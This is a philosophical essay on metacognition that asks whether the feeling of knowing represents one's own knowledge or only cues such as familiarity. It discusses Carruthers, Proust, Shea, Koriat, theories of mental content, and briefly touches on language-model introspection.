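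If there are two mechanisms, damage to one might also leave the other intact. Some researchers have argued that people with schizophrenia can read other minds but have trouble monitoring their own, and that autistic people show the opposite pattern. Carruthers disputed both claims in 2009. The later results with autistic adults favour him on the second, because the adults had trouble judging their own confidence as well as reading other minds.

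Georges Rey, in another comment on the essay, suggests that the brain tags some representations to show which process produced them, much as a computer adds ".doc" or ".jpg" to file names. People can use the tags to tell, for instance, a doubt from a judgment. He denies that he needs a general theory of when people use them. People sometimes fail to see things right in front of them, but we don't conclude that they can't see. Similarly, a student who ignores her tags because she wants to feel less guilty may still have them. Rey admits he hasn't shown that inattention explains the errors. But he seems right that occasional errors, even striking ones, don't show that people lack an ability.

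Rey's main argument is that people often have too little evidence to interpret. Lying awake in bed, he has an ache in his leg, a jingle in his head, images of Paris and a sudden memory of a neighbour. He is confident that he is looking forward to Paris and resents the neighbour, but he doubts that he could infer this from such a jumble. Carruthers thinks that imagery, inner speech and feelings might be enough. Rey replies that the mere possibility does not settle the matter. Vision scientists face a similar problem in explaining how people see depth from a flat pattern of light on the retina, and have found principles that partly solve it, but nobody has done this for self-interpretation.

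The objection has some force against a theory of all attitudes, but less against one of feelings of knowing. Koriat's experiments identify several cues and show that changing them changes people's judgments. A monitor would have to detect a belief that the person can't currently retrieve, so it would be very similar to Hart's. Even a dual-method theorist therefore has good reason to say that people infer their feelings of knowing.

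One of Fernández's examples is closer to these cases. He knows that he believes neither that the number of stars is even nor that it is odd. He has no opinion, so there is no assertion in inner speech for him to interpret. Carruthers could say that the mindreading system receives something else, perhaps a sense of drawing a blank. The example would then be similar to knowing at once that one doesn't know the President's telephone number.

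### Byrne's objections

Byrne challenges the role Carruthers gives to mindreading even where Carruthers says access is direct. On Carruthers's account, a mindreading system that receives a visual representation of a red tomato, and has the concept of seeing, can produce the belief "I see a red tomato". Byrne objects that the presence of a tomato is poor evidence that I see it, since I might know it is there because I feel it in my hand. He grants that Carruthers has insightful things to say about this, but thinks Carruthers underestimates the difficulty.

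According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it is also unclear why the mindreading system should be involved. "Access to a belief" can mean access to what I believe, or access to the fact that I believe it. Suppose I think that Louise, an expert on British history, must know that the Battle of Hastings was in 1066. To reach this conclusion, my mindreading system has to use what I believe about the date. Ori Friedman and Adam Petrashek argued that the system should then be able to attribute the belief to me without any interpretation. Byrne replies that the system needs only the date, not the information that I believe it.

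This reply helps Carruthers with beliefs but creates a problem for him with perception. The mindreading system receives information about the tomato, but so do many other systems, and receiving it isn't enough to explain how I know that I see the tomato. Cues raise the same issue, because a system could receive the letter C without receiving the information that the letter came easily to mind.

Byrne also defends his own view that people can infer their beliefs from claims about the world. Carruthers argues that this view brings back inner sense if I answer the question about whales without inner speech. If I answer it in inner speech, he thinks Byrne's account becomes a form of expressivism (roughly, the view that "I believe that whales are mammals" expresses my belief without reporting a discovery about it). Byrne thinks I can answer without inner speech, and denies that this brings back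 inner sense.

The two views are closer than this exchange suggests. In his reply to Fernández, Carruthers says that outward-looking accounts like Byrne's are right about how people come to *say* what they believe. He and Byrne disagree about whether I get from thinking about whales to knowing what I believe by inference or by hearing my own answer. On both views I end up with the thought "I believe that whales are mammals", which is about my own mind, although I didn't observe the belief itself.

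### Why monkeys and people come out differently

Carruthers's claims about monkeys and people can look inconsistent. A monkey declines a memory test because no image comes to mind, and a student says "I don't know" because no name comes to mind. Both seem to rely on much the same cue, yet Carruthers calls only the student's judgment higher-order.

Carruthers's claims are consistent because he classifies a judgment by whether we have to attribute a concept of a mental state to explain it, not by whether it came from a cue or whether the cue was private. The monkey's judgment can be explained by its beliefs about the picture and the food. If the student means what she says, she applies the concept of knowledge to herself. She may well have inferred that she doesn't know, but that doesn't change the classification.

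By the same test, many human feelings of knowing belong in the same category as the monkey's choice. A quiz contestant may reach for the buzzer before she has thought of an answer, and a student may keep working on a question because it feels promising. Reder and Ritter's participants decided within moments whether to retrieve an answer or calculate it. None of them needed to think "I know this". Carruthers could treat their feelings, like the macaque's, as responses that make an action seem more or less attractive.

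The contestant makes a higher-order judgment if she tells her teammate, "Don't say it, I know this one." So does someone who decides that a question is familiar only because of last night's quiz, and that she doesn't know the answer. Confidence in an answer could be higher-order or not, depending on whether "80% sure" is about what the speaker knows or about Canberra.

The same feeling can occur with or without a higher-order judgment. A student may linger over a question for several seconds before it occurs to her that she knows the answer, and the feeling need not change when she has this thought. On Carruthers's theory, her mindreading system has now interpreted the feeling, so she has a higher-order judgment as well.

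Such a judgment is higher-order if it uses a concept of a mental state, but it may be higher-order without one. Carruthers and Williams came to think that an animal can represent an answer as *unknown* without such a concept. If they are right, the student's feeling might represent something about her search before she interprets it.

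## The view that monitoring needs no representation of mental states

A student who lingers over a question because it feels promising has assessed her own search in some way, even if it hasn't occurred to her that she knows the answer. The philosopher Joëlle Proust thinks this assessment is enough for metacognition. She calls it procedural metacognition, and argues that people, monkeys and infants can engage in it without any concept of a belief or a memory.

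Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, contrasts procedural metacognition with conceptual metacognition, in which people evaluate themselves using beliefs and theories about their abilities and the task. This is close to Koriat's distinction between experience-based and information-based judgments, but Proust adds that procedural evaluations bear on a first-order state without referring to it. So a feeling of knowing can be metacognitive because it evaluates and guides the person's own thinking, even if it is not a metarepresentation.

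### Judging a search by how it goes

Proust (2016), in *How does metacognition work?*, considers someone who feels that she knows a name but can't yet retrieve it. According to Proust, her brain predicts whether she will succeed by using the *vehicle*, which is the activity that carries a thought, rather than the thought's content. Similarly, someone who doesn't speak Finnish can often hear that a Finnish speaker is struggling to find a word. Proust denies that the person glimpses the name in memory or infers what she knows by interpreting herself. The cues her brain uses include how soon neural activity begins, how intense it is and how coherent it is. Prolonged incoherence, for example, predicts failure.

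The brain learns from experience what these cues are worth. Proust cites a model in which the learning signal is the difference between present confidence *c* and the confidence *ĉ* that past experience would lead one to expect:

δ = *c* − *ĉ*.

Le Pelley's learning rule also uses a difference of this kind, but between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expects. Here the feedback can come from the activity itself, so a person may learn from an unusually smooth search before anyone tells her whether her answer is right.

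The prediction becomes conscious as a noetic feeling, which is positive or negative and varies in intensity. For Proust, having such a feeling means sensing an affordance, or opportunity for action. A chair offers an opportunity to sit, and a memory search that is going well offers an opportunity to remember. The feeling therefore represents the prospect of success in a mental action. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Proust compares this to what Peter Strawson called feature-placing. The sentence "It's raining" places rain in the vicinity without describing any particular object. A feeling of knowing might likewise amount to "promising here", with no mention of a memory or of the person who has it.

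### Children who evaluate better than they report

If Proust is right, children should be able to evaluate their own thinking before they can describe it. In an experiment she ran with Paulus and Sodian, three-and-a-half-year-olds learned which object went with which animal, then tried to pick the right object from four options and rated their confidence on a row of five smileys. They reported no more confidence for pairs they remembered than for pairs they didn't, but they looked longer at the confident smileys when they had chosen correctly.

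Earlier, Lyons and Ghetti had found that young children's verbal reports of confidence matched their decisions to skip a question. But they had first taught the children to put their uncertainty into words. Bernard, Proust and Clément found that three-year-olds without this training still skipped trials sensibly, and that this ability was unrelated to their performance on tests of false-belief understanding.

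Goupil and Kouider studied infants of 12 and 18 months. They hid a toy in one of two boxes, and after a delay the infants pointed to the box they wanted to explore. The toy was out of reach in a hidden pocket, so the researchers could measure how long an infant kept searching. Search time depended on the delay in combination with whether the infant had pointed to the right box. Proust argues that the strength of the infants' memories can't explain this result, because memory strength would predict an effect of delay alone. This argument seems too quick, because a memory can be stronger on one trial than on another with the same delay, and an infant with a stronger memory will tend both to choose correctly and to search for longer.

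The smiley experiment is better evidence that children can be sensitive to their own accuracy without being able to report it. But a child who looks longer at a confident smiley might just be more confident that the dog goes with the ball. Proust needs a further argument to show that the child is evaluating her own thinking.

### Five differences from metarepresentation

Proust has argued that metacognition has three properties that metarepresentation lacks, and lacks two that metarepresentation has.

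Causal contiguity means, roughly, that an evaluation depends causally on the activity it evaluates. Anna's sense that a name is about to come to her depends on her trying to recall it now. But she can think that Napoleon expected to win at Waterloo without taking part in his thinking.

Epistemic transparency is harder to define. It seems to mean that exercising a cognitive ability puts someone in a position to know that she has it. Adding 17 and 8, for example, puts Anna in a position to know that she can add them. By contrast, she can know that her accountant knows how much tax she owes without knowing the amount herself. Transparency can't mean that the content is always available, because Anna can feel that she knows a name she can't recall. Nor can it mean that the feeling is always right, because some people feel sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

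Procedural reflexivity means that an evaluation concerns the thinker's own activity because of how it arises, so she doesn't need to identify herself. When Anna finds a sum difficult, she doesn't need to ask whose sum it is. But if she watches an old recording of herself and thinks "that girl is struggling", she may not realise that she is the girl.

Metarepresentation allows open-ended recursion. Anna can think that Ben thinks that she thinks he knows the answer, and she can always add another layer. A feeling of uncertainty has no such recursive structure. Metarepresentation is also inferentially promiscuous: it can combine with almost any other belief to produce new conclusions. From "I know the capital" and "anyone who knows the capital can join the team", Anna can infer that she can join the team. Her feeling of knowing can't serve as a premise until she forms a belief based on it.

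These differences make a good case that a feeling about a search isn't a belief about it, but they show less about what the feeling represents. Recursion and inferential promiscuity are features of conceptual thought about any subject. Seeing a tomato lacks both, but it still represents the tomato. Causal contiguity concerns where an evaluation comes from, which doesn't settle what it is about.

In the interview with Marshall, Proust also asks why people should have to start a task before they can predict whether they will succeed, if they evaluate themselves only by attributing mental states. Carruthers can answer that trying to recall a name produces images and feelings, which Anna's mindreading system can then interpret.

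A better argument comes from illusions that persist after people learn about them. Nussinson and Koriat asked participants to judge how hard anagrams would be for someone who didn't know the solutions. Participants who had seen the solution to an anagram rated it as easier. They corrected their ratings when they learned about this bias, but it returned when they had to compare anagrams under time pressure. Their beliefs about the task had changed without changing how easy the anagrams felt. This suggests that such feelings don't come from people's theories about their own minds, though Carruthers could accept this and argue that people still need to interpret the feelings.

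### Is this Carruthers's theory again?

A commenter on Proust's 2016 essay suggested that her theory wasn't so different from Carruthers's, because both deny that people have direct access to the contents of their attitudes and both seem to hold that people infer these contents from sensory cues. Proust accepted the first point but rejected the second. In Carruthers's view, Anna uses images and feelings to work out what she thinks. Proust holds that the dynamics of Anna's search predict success by themselves, so her evaluation doesn't require her to work out any content.

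She added that Carruthers relies on a general working memory and a specialised mindreading system, neither of which her theory needs. She also pointed to animals that seem to predict their own accuracy but can't read minds as people do. Carruthers denies that these animals monitor their accuracy, so in her view the theories are incompatible.

Proust's and Carruthers's accounts may still describe different stages of the same process. Anna could decide to keep trying in the way Proust describes, and then form the belief "I know the capital" in the way Carruthers describes. Proust says that people construct representations of themselves by inference, and cites Carruthers in support. But they disagree about whether anything monitors the search before mindreading begins.

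### From a feeling to "I know it"

Jérôme Dokic and Santiago Arango-Muñoz have tried to explain how a feeling leads to an explicit judgment about oneself. Arango-Muñoz's *Metacognitive Feelings, Self-Ascriptions and Mental Actions* (2014) starts from Dokic's argument about Lima, which relies on the same gap in Byrne's method as the Canberra case. I can sometimes say that I know the capital of Peru before I have any city in mind, and so before I have a premise to reason from.

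Dokic thinks I rely on a feeling of knowing, and he compares me to a water diviner. The diviner's bodily sensations vary with the presence of underground water, so she can use them to find water without sensing the water itself. Likewise, a feeling of knowing is mainly a bodily sensation that varies with whether I can retrieve the name. Dokic thinks the feeling also acquires a content such as "I can do this", where "this" is the cognitive task. I then use learned heuristics to get from the feeling to a judgment about the task or about my own mind.

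Arango-Muñoz objects that this leaves a gap, because the same bodily sensation could have many interpretations. He fills it with a model that has two levels. At the lower level, a monitoring mechanism uses cues to produce a feeling, without scanning any mental states. At the higher level, the mindreading system interprets the feeling in light of its positive or negative quality and the context. A positive feeling after a question about Peru might lead to "I know it", while a negative one might lead to "I've forgotten". He describes the two possible effects of a feeling as rules:

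- If you have a feeling of knowing, try to remember.
- If you have a feeling of knowing, form the belief "I can remember".

People can follow either rule without the other. For example, someone doing mental arithmetic may check a doubtful step without forming any belief about herself, and someone rushing out of the house may believe she is forgetting something and leave anyway. Arango-Muñoz admits that talk of rules is partly a metaphor, since people usually can't state the rules and researchers don't yet know whether the mind contains anything like them.

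The rule for forming a belief lacks the guarantee that Byrne's method has, since a feeling of knowing can easily give me a false belief about what I can remember. Arango-Muñoz counts this as an advantage because people do make such mistakes.

On Arango-Muñoz's model, the judgment "I know the capital of Peru" is inferred from a feeling, and it is higher-order because the mindreading system supplies the concept of knowledge. It is unclear whether the feeling itself is also higher-order. Arango-Muñoz describes it as an affect directed towards a mental state, process or disposition. If he means that the feeling represents what it is directed towards, then higher-order content is present before mindreading begins.

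### Shea's intermediate view

Nicholas Shea argues that such feelings do represent cognitive processes, although they involve no concepts of them. In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, he asks how drawing a conclusion differs from merely having one thought cause another. He uses Paul Boghossian's example of a man who, whenever he thinks "I'm having so much fun", then thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The content of the first thought causes the second, but the man has no sense that the second follows from the first.

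One could say that an ordinary reasoner believes that her conclusion follows from her premises, but young children may reason without the concepts this requires. The belief could also become another premise, and she would then need a further belief that her conclusion follows from the larger set of premises, and so on. If we appeal only to first-order processes, we avoid this regress but can't explain what the man lacks.

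Shea's answer is a feeling of reliability. Suppose that if a card is green at the top, it is red at the bottom. Told that the card is green at the top, most people immediately see that it is red at the bottom. Told instead that it is not red at the bottom, they may feel less secure in concluding that it is not green at the top, though this is equally valid. Shea thinks the feeling is more than first-order because it concerns the process it regulates. He gives roughly this argument that it has representational content:

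1. The feeling tends to be stronger when an inference is of a reliable kind.
2. It affects whether the thinker relies on the inference or stops to check, and later successes and contradictions adjust it.
3. It is useful in this role because of its connection with reliability.
4. So it plausibly represents the inference as reliable, and is incorrect if the inference is not.

Shea counts a representation as a metarepresentation if its correctness depends on a contentful feature of a mental representation or cognitive process, whether or not it contains concepts. By the same reasoning, a feeling of knowing could represent that a memory search will succeed, even in someone with no concept of memory.

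This is more plausible than the simple theory that a state represents whatever it reliably varies with. A feeling of reliability may vary more closely with the ease of an inference than with its reliability, but ease wouldn't explain why it helps to stop and check when the feeling is weak. But Shea's feeling of reliability is still a hypothesis. The experiments he cites mostly measure how right a conclusion feels, which also depends on whether the conclusion is plausible. His argument for representational content is easier to accept for feelings whose role psychologists have studied directly, such as the feeling of knowing.

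### Does monitoring need a mechanism of its own?

Greely (2021), in *Epistemic feelings, metacognition, and the Lima problem*, criticises a view he calls evaluativism and associates with Proust, Dokic and Arango-Muñoz. On this view, noetic feelings belong to a distinct, primitive mechanism with its own inputs, which are heuristics that correlate with the presence of content the person can't access. Greely notes that Dokic doesn't fully commit to a distinct mechanism. Greely calls the view "unmotivated, unsupported, and ill-conceived".

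Some of Greely's objections concern what experiments measure. Arango-Muñoz cites work by Whittlesea and Williams as evidence that ease of processing produces feelings of familiarity. They measured familiarity by counting false alarms, the times when participants in a recognition test mistook new items for old ones. Greely regards this as a first-order measure, since a participant who says that a word was on the list has judged the word and not her own memory. He also thinks that a link between partial recall and the feeling of knowing is compatible with direct access.

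An evaluativist could reply with Koriat's finding that recalling wrong letters also raises the feeling of knowing. This finding counts against direct access to the answer, but it doesn't show that a separate mechanism produces the feeling, because the letters came from the same attempt at retrieval. Proust also cites recordings from rats in which some neurons' activity correlated with the accuracy of a choice but not with the expected reward. But those neurons might have used the same evidence as the choice. Greely therefore seems right to demand more evidence for a separate mechanism.

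This matters less for Proust's wider view than it might seem. Greely concludes that noetic feelings may still be a nonconceptual form of metacognition, and that this would be significant if true. A process can monitor a search using the same inputs as the search itself, just as a driver can judge her speed from the same view of the road that she uses to steer.

### Are the feelings about the task?

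Carruthers objects instead that noetic feelings are first-order, because they concern the world or the task and not the person's cognition. He and Ritchie asked whether someone who feels uncertain feels bad about the chance that her memory is wrong or about the chance that she will miss a reward.

Proust replies that confidence and reward can vary independently. When experimenters change the payoffs in a memory task, people become more or less willing to answer, but they remain more confident about the same items as before. This is a good reply if Carruthers means that uncertainty is only about rewards, but it is less effective if he means that confidence is about the answer. Someone who is more confident in "Canberra" than in "Lima" could simply be assigning a higher probability to one fact about the world than to another.

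Carruthers also argues that Proust's definition is so broad as to be trivial. The brain predicts and corrects its own activity when it moves an arm or combines sight with touch, so these processes might count as metacognitive too. Proust replies that metacognition controls activities with an informational goal, through conscious feelings that a person can use or ignore. In the discussion of her 2016 essay, she contrasts squinting, which a person does to see better, with the reflex that narrows the pupil in bright light to protect the eye.

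Her reply prevents the definition from covering everything, but it doesn't show that the feelings are about cognition. A novelist who commented on the essay pressed this point by asking why the experience of darkness isn't metacognitive, given that people slow down in a dark room because they can't see well. Proust answered that darkness is a condition in the world, and that only an evaluation of how well one can see in it would be metacognitive. The novelist replied that it was hard to see what evidence could distinguish an evaluation of one's sight from an evaluation of the light. Proust thought neuroscience could eventually find the difference in how the brain processes the information.

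### Verbal and substantive disagreements

Some of these disputes, including part of the one about monkeys, depend on whether "metacognition" means any monitoring and control of one's own cognition or only the kind that represents mental states. Proust thinks Carruthers's account of curiosity might describe much the same thing as procedural metacognition, once Carruthers explains how an animal detects a gap in its information. It is a substantive question whether the animal merely registers that it lacks an answer or monitors how uncertain it is.

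The word "metarepresentation" causes a similar problem. Proust denies that noetic feelings are metarepresentations, partly because she thinks metarepresentation requires concepts. Shea requires only that a representation's correctness depend on the right kind of fact about a representation or cognitive process. If Proust agrees that a feeling of knowing is incorrect when the search fails, she and Shea may be describing the same feeling in different words. If a higher-order representation only has to have the system's own cognitive state as its content, such a feeling could be higher-order without any concept of knowledge.

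Proust could resist this by denying that the feeling can be correct or incorrect. Perhaps it is only a recommendation to act, such as "keep trying". A recommendation can be bad without being false, and it needn't describe the state of the search. This would distinguish Proust's view from Shea's. But if the feeling were only a recommendation to keep trying, we would expect a strong one to make people try harder whatever their goals. Thiede and Dunlosky's participants instead chose different items to restudy depending on their goals. This would be easier to explain if the feeling indicated how well they were likely to remember an item, and they used that information to decide what to restudy.

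## When a judgment is about one's knowledge and not about the cue

Students who use a feeling to decide what to restudy treat it as a guide to what they will remember, even though it arose from something else, such as the familiarity of a question. Perception gives us good reason to think that a feeling can be about something other than what it arose from.

### Seeing distance from cues

Perception goes beyond its cues with distance, as it does with the painted wall that looks curved. The visual system estimates distance from cues such as relative size, haze and blur. If a photographer blurs the top and bottom of a picture of a real railway, the train looks like a model on a table. The viewer misperceives the train's size and distance, although the picture really is blurred.

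We can turn this into an argument about knowledge judgments:

1. People infer distance from cues, and the resulting experience is about distance.
2. People infer that they know something from cues, such as familiarity.
3. So a judgment that someone inferred from familiarity could likewise be about her knowledge.

The argument seems sound, but it only shows that such a judgment could be about something other than the cue. It doesn't establish what the judgment is about. The thought that the capital is Canberra is also about something other than the familiarity of the question, and so is a prediction that one will do well on a test.

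It helps to ask why perception is about distant things in the first place. *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who asked why we hear the doorbell and not the vibration of our own eardrums. One of his answers appeals to perceptual constancy. When a friend walks away, her image on the retina shrinks, but she doesn't seem to shrink. If *s* is her height, *d* her distance and *θ* the angle she takes up in the visual field, then for small angles

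*s* ≈ *θd*.

When *d* doubles, *θ* halves, but the estimate of her height stays the same. An experience that stays the same while the retinal image changes is hard to interpret as an experience of the retinal image.

The feeling of knowing has much less constancy than this. Suppose *f* is the familiarity of a question and *e* is the part that comes from last night's quiz. Someone with constancy would judge her knowledge by *f* − *e*, so hearing the question at the quiz would make no difference. People can make this correction, but on Koriat's view they seldom do. Using several cues is not enough either. If people simply add them up, an irrelevant rise in one will still raise the total.

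Another difference is that people can notice and report familiarity, but cannot attend to their own retinal images. So a person could plausibly mean "this question is familiar", but not "my retinal image is small".

Distance causes haze, but knowing the capital of Australia doesn't cause the question to sound familiar. Usually the knowledge and the familiarity both result from past encounters with the subject. I don't think this difference matters much for what the judgment is about. Someone who sees a barometer fall can predict rain, and her prediction is about rain even though low pressure causes both the reading and the rain.

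### Are illusions of knowing mistakes?

A person can feel sure that she knows an answer and turn out not to know it, as happened with some of the questions in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (Koriat, 1995). Calling this an illusion assumes that the feeling was about her knowledge. The feeling may instead have correctly represented familiarity, or how much had come to mind, and she was unwise to rely on it.

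When someone claims to know something and then finds out she doesn't, her reaction is a useful guide to what she meant. Suppose she says she knows the capital, then sees a list of four cities and none of them looks familiar. If she had claimed only that the question was familiar, she would have nothing to take back, because the question is as familiar as ever. But people in her position say things like "I thought I knew it", which is good evidence that the judgment was about her knowledge.

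The feeling is a less clear case. Shea argues that misrepresentation explains why behaviour fails. Suppose she searches her memory for a minute and finds nothing. If the feeling misrepresented her as having the answer, that explains both why she searched and why the search failed. If it correctly represented familiarity, then to explain the failure we must also suppose that she falsely assumed she could answer familiar questions. But in assuming that, she would be representing her own abilities. If she made no such assumption, and familiarity simply made her search for longer, it isn't obvious that the feeling represents anything. So the main alternative to saying that the feeling misrepresents her knowledge may be that it represents nothing, rather than that it correctly represents familiarity.

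Vision provides a similar case. Peters and Azimi Asrari cite Winter and Peters, who found that wrong expectations about how noisy peripheral vision is could explain why people's confidence in what they see there can fail to match their accuracy. On this account, someone could be right about what she saw but wrong about how well she saw it. The explanation assumes that the brain represents its own uncertainty, so it can't prove that the brain does, but it shows what a mistake about one's own perception would look like.

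### Why good calibration cannot decide

Koriat (1998), in *Illusions of Knowing*, describes it as puzzling that people are generally accurate in monitoring their knowledge. This accuracy may not show that their judgments are about their knowledge. The usual standard of accuracy for confidence in an answer is calibration. Someone is well calibrated if she is right about 80% of the time when she is 80% sure, about 60% when 60% sure, and so on.

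Suppose that she has answered "Canberra" and is 80% sure. Let *a* be her answer and *c* the capital of Australia. Her answer is correct if *a* = *c*. Since she knows that *a* is Canberra,

P(*a* = *c*) = P(*c* = Canberra).

The probability that her answer is correct is therefore the same as the probability of a fact about Australia. Whether we take her "80%" to be about her answer or about Australia, the number is the same, and the same fact makes it right or wrong. The two interpretations will get the same score on every measure of calibration and on every measure of how well her ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

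A person can also be perfectly calibrated without knowing which of their answers are wrong. Someone who usually gets four out of five quiz questions right could achieve this by reporting 80% confidence in every answer.

Her confidence that her answer is correct equals her confidence that Canberra is the capital only while she knows what she answered. Suppose she writes "Canberra" on a slip of paper, seals it in an envelope and forgets the name by morning. She can still be 80% sure that the answer in the envelope is correct, but there is no longer any city she is 80% sure is the capital.

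Being correct also differs from knowing, because people sometimes guess correctly. If *k* is the probability that she knows the answer and *g* is the probability that a guess would be right, then

P(correct) = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*.

With four options and blind guessing, a *k* of 0.4 gives a 55% chance of being correct. She could reasonably say she is 55% sure she chose the right city but only 40% sure she knew it. An experimenter who scored the 40% against her correct answers would call her underconfident, although she may have judged her knowledge perfectly.

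### Cases that separate the interpretations

To find out what "I'm 80% sure I know it" is about, we need cases in which the three candidates come apart:

| Case | If it is about familiarity | If it is about Australia | If it is about her knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No city has come to mind yet | She can make the judgment | She has no city to assign 80% to | She can make the judgment |
| She forgets her answer overnight, but the question is just as familiar | She can stand by it | She can stand by it, since the answer in the envelope is as likely to be right | She should withdraw it |
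| Hearing the question repeatedly raises her rating, but she learns nothing new | She can stand by the increase | She should withdraw the increase | She should withdraw the increase |

The entries describe only what she should do once she knows the facts. Before then, her rating can follow familiarity if that is her only evidence, even though the rating is a judgment about her knowledge.

A first-order theorist might reply that when no city has come to mind, the person still has several candidates in the background. If she gives Canberra a probability of 0.5, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.2, she can expect her best guess to be right half the time. This is plausible for someone who is hesitating between cities, but less plausible for someone who rejects every city she can think of and still insists that she would recognise the right one.

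The deflationist's other reply was that she only expects to do well on a multiple-choice test. Experimenters could check this by making the wrong options easy to rule out. If the choices are Canberra, Tokyo, Paris and Cairo, people who have never learned the capital of Australia can work it out. Someone who is predicting her performance should become more confident when she hears what the options will be, while someone who is judging her knowledge should say that she will probably choose correctly but doesn't know the answer.

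Forgetting is harder to study because it may also make the question less familiar. Experimenters could instead let two groups hear a question equally often and tell only one group the answer. If that group gave higher ratings, how often they had heard the question couldn't explain the difference. (With a language model, researchers can use fine-tuning, or further training, to change what it knows while keeping the question fixed.) Higher ratings would still not show that people had detected the answer itself, since learning it might have made other things come to mind more easily.

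Psychologists have already tested part of the repetition case. In several studies Koriat cites, people saw parts of a question beforehand, which raised their feeling of knowing without improving their memory. These results show what the ratings depend on, but not what they are about. It would be more informative to tell people afterwards which questions they had seen and ask them to rate their knowledge again. One of the studies Koriat cites on such corrections concerned false recognition, so it isn't direct evidence about the feeling of knowing.

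### Ramsey's job-description challenge

So far we have assumed that the feeling of knowing represents something. The philosopher William Ramsey thinks cognitive scientists make this kind of assumption too easily. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he asks them to explain how a state serves as a representation in a physical system, which he calls the job-description challenge. He distinguishes this from the question of what the state is about. If we can explain everything the state does by calling it a reliable relay, we gain nothing by also calling it a representation.

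A gun's firing pin is a clear example of a relay. It responds reliably to the trigger and makes the gun fire, but it doesn't represent the trigger. A thermostat's bimetallic strip bends as the room warms, and we can explain how this switches off the heating without saying that the strip represents the temperature.

Ramsey thinks that many of the "representations" in neuroscience are really relays, but he accepts representations that form part of a map or model. He illustrates the difference with imaginary cars on an S-shaped track. In one car, a rod turns the steering wheel away from whatever pushes it in. In another, a rudder moves along a groove, and the front wheels point the same way as the rudder. This car stays on the track because the groove has the same shape as the track, so it helps to describe the groove as a map, whereas the rod only needs something to push it.

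Familiarity that merely prolongs a search works like the rod. A student planning her revision may have something more like the groove. She thinks she is good at European capitals, poor at African ones and hopeless at Pacific ones. She uses this picture of her knowledge to decide what to study, which quiz questions to take and when to doubt her answers. To explain why her plans succeed or fail, we have to compare the picture with what she knows. A single feeling of knowing isn't a picture of this kind, though it could contribute to one.

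*Representation Re-construed* defends a different standard, by which detectors can be representations as long as we think of the system they belong to as an organism. A person's response to familiarity might then qualify where a thermostat's strip wouldn't, but we would still have to decide whether the response represented familiarity or knowledge.

Ward (2026) argues that directive states, whose role is to prompt action, are representations only if they can be separated from particular behaviours. The feeling of knowing seems to meet this condition, since people with different goals can act on it differently. In *Metacognitive Feelings*, Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024) propose that such feelings both describe a person's situation and direct what she does.

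### What theories of content imply

If the feeling does represent something, a theory of content should specify what. Informational theories start from how strongly states are correlated. In Dretske's early version, a state carries the information that something is so only if, given certain background conditions, the state makes it certain. A feeling of knowing is never that reliable, so it wouldn't carry the information that one knows. Sebastián and Artiga point out in *Information and Metacognition* that the theory also leaves no room for misrepresentation.

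They examine a later theory by Usher, which compares probabilities instead of requiring certainty. A state *R* represents *S* if:

- *R* is more likely given *S* than given anything else that *R* might represent;
- *S* is more likely given *R* than given any other representation.

Suppose that a student faces 100 questions, of which 50 are familiar. She knows the answers to 40 of the familiar ones and 10 of the unfamiliar ones. She has a strong feeling of knowing for 90% of the familiar questions and 10% of the unfamiliar ones, whether or not she knows the answer. Then

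P(feeling | familiar) = 0.9 and P(feeling | known) = (36 + 1)/50 = 0.74.

The feeling goes more closely with familiarity, so on this theory it doesn't represent her knowledge.

Sebastián and Artiga show that the theory has trouble distinguishing representations of the world from representations of other representations, which weakens what looks like a strong argument for the deflationary view. When someone sees a red ball move, her brain represents its colour and motion separately before combining them. The combined representation will usually correlate with the earlier representation of motion at least as closely as with the ball. The theory can therefore imply that she is representing her own representation of motion when she is only watching a ball. This would make ordinary vision higher-order, a result that deflationists would want to avoid.

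The theory can also go wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose a person thinks "I know it's Canberra" only when her evidence is very good. This thought may be a better sign that the capital is Canberra than the bare thought "Canberra", and on the theory that would count in favour of the thought being about Australia. Chris Eliasmith tried to solve part of the problem by excluding causes that belong to the system's own computations. Sebastián and Artiga object that this would rule out many representations of one's own mind by definition.

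Functional theories explain what a state means by what it is for. A blow to the head might make someone think of a dog, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, we don't want to say that her thought means a blow to the head. Dretske appealed to function to deal with such cases. According to *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, this is also the most popular way to allow for error. A state whose function is to carry information can fail to do so, just as a heart can fail to pump blood.

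One thing the feeling of knowing does is guide search. Let *B* be the benefit of finding an answer and *C* the cost of looking for it. If a search succeeds whenever the answer is in memory, and only then, it is worthwhile when

P(the answer is in memory) × *B* > *C*.

Familiarity matters here only as evidence about memory. So if the feeling's function is to guide search, it makes sense to say that it represents the answer as being in memory, or perhaps the search as likely to succeed. Either content would be about the person's own cognition. But if learning shaped the feeling only because it led to rewards, its function might be to indicate rewards. We would need to know more about the feeling's history to tell which function it has.

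Under functional theories, some higher-order content may also be very easy to have. Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that certain learning signals in the brain are about other representations. The difference *r* − *V* in the simple learning rule used earlier to illustrate Le Pelley's view is a signal of this type. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* interprets Shea's account as saying that such a signal indicates that an estimate of reward is inaccurate. If this is right, an animal that learns only from rewards could have higher-order representations, but they would be about its estimates of reward, not about its memory or whether it knows anything.

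### Three kinds of evidence

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, don't try to choose between theories of content. They ask what evidence would support the claim that a state is about a system's own processing. Their example is a language model whose internal activity researchers have altered. Suppose that the alteration makes one of the model's internal vectors unusually long, and that this makes the model more likely to write "my activations were altered". The sentence would be accurate, but a simple detector of length could explain it. They suggest looking for three further properties, while accepting that none of them would be conclusive:

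- The state generalises in a way that suits its proposed content.
- Later processes use it as information about the system's processing, for example to hedge an answer.
- The proposed content can be distinguished from the cue that triggers the state.

Although their paper is about language models, we can apply the same list to a human feeling of knowing.

People have the feeling about names, strings of letters and invented vocabulary, but this isn't very informative, because any kind of question can be familiar. More significantly, different cues can produce the feeling, including the familiarity of a question and fragments of an answer. This makes it unlikely that the feeling is about any one cue. It could still be about what the cues have in common, which according to Koriat is that they reflect the person's own processing. The feeling would then be about her own thinking, but not specifically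 about what she knows.

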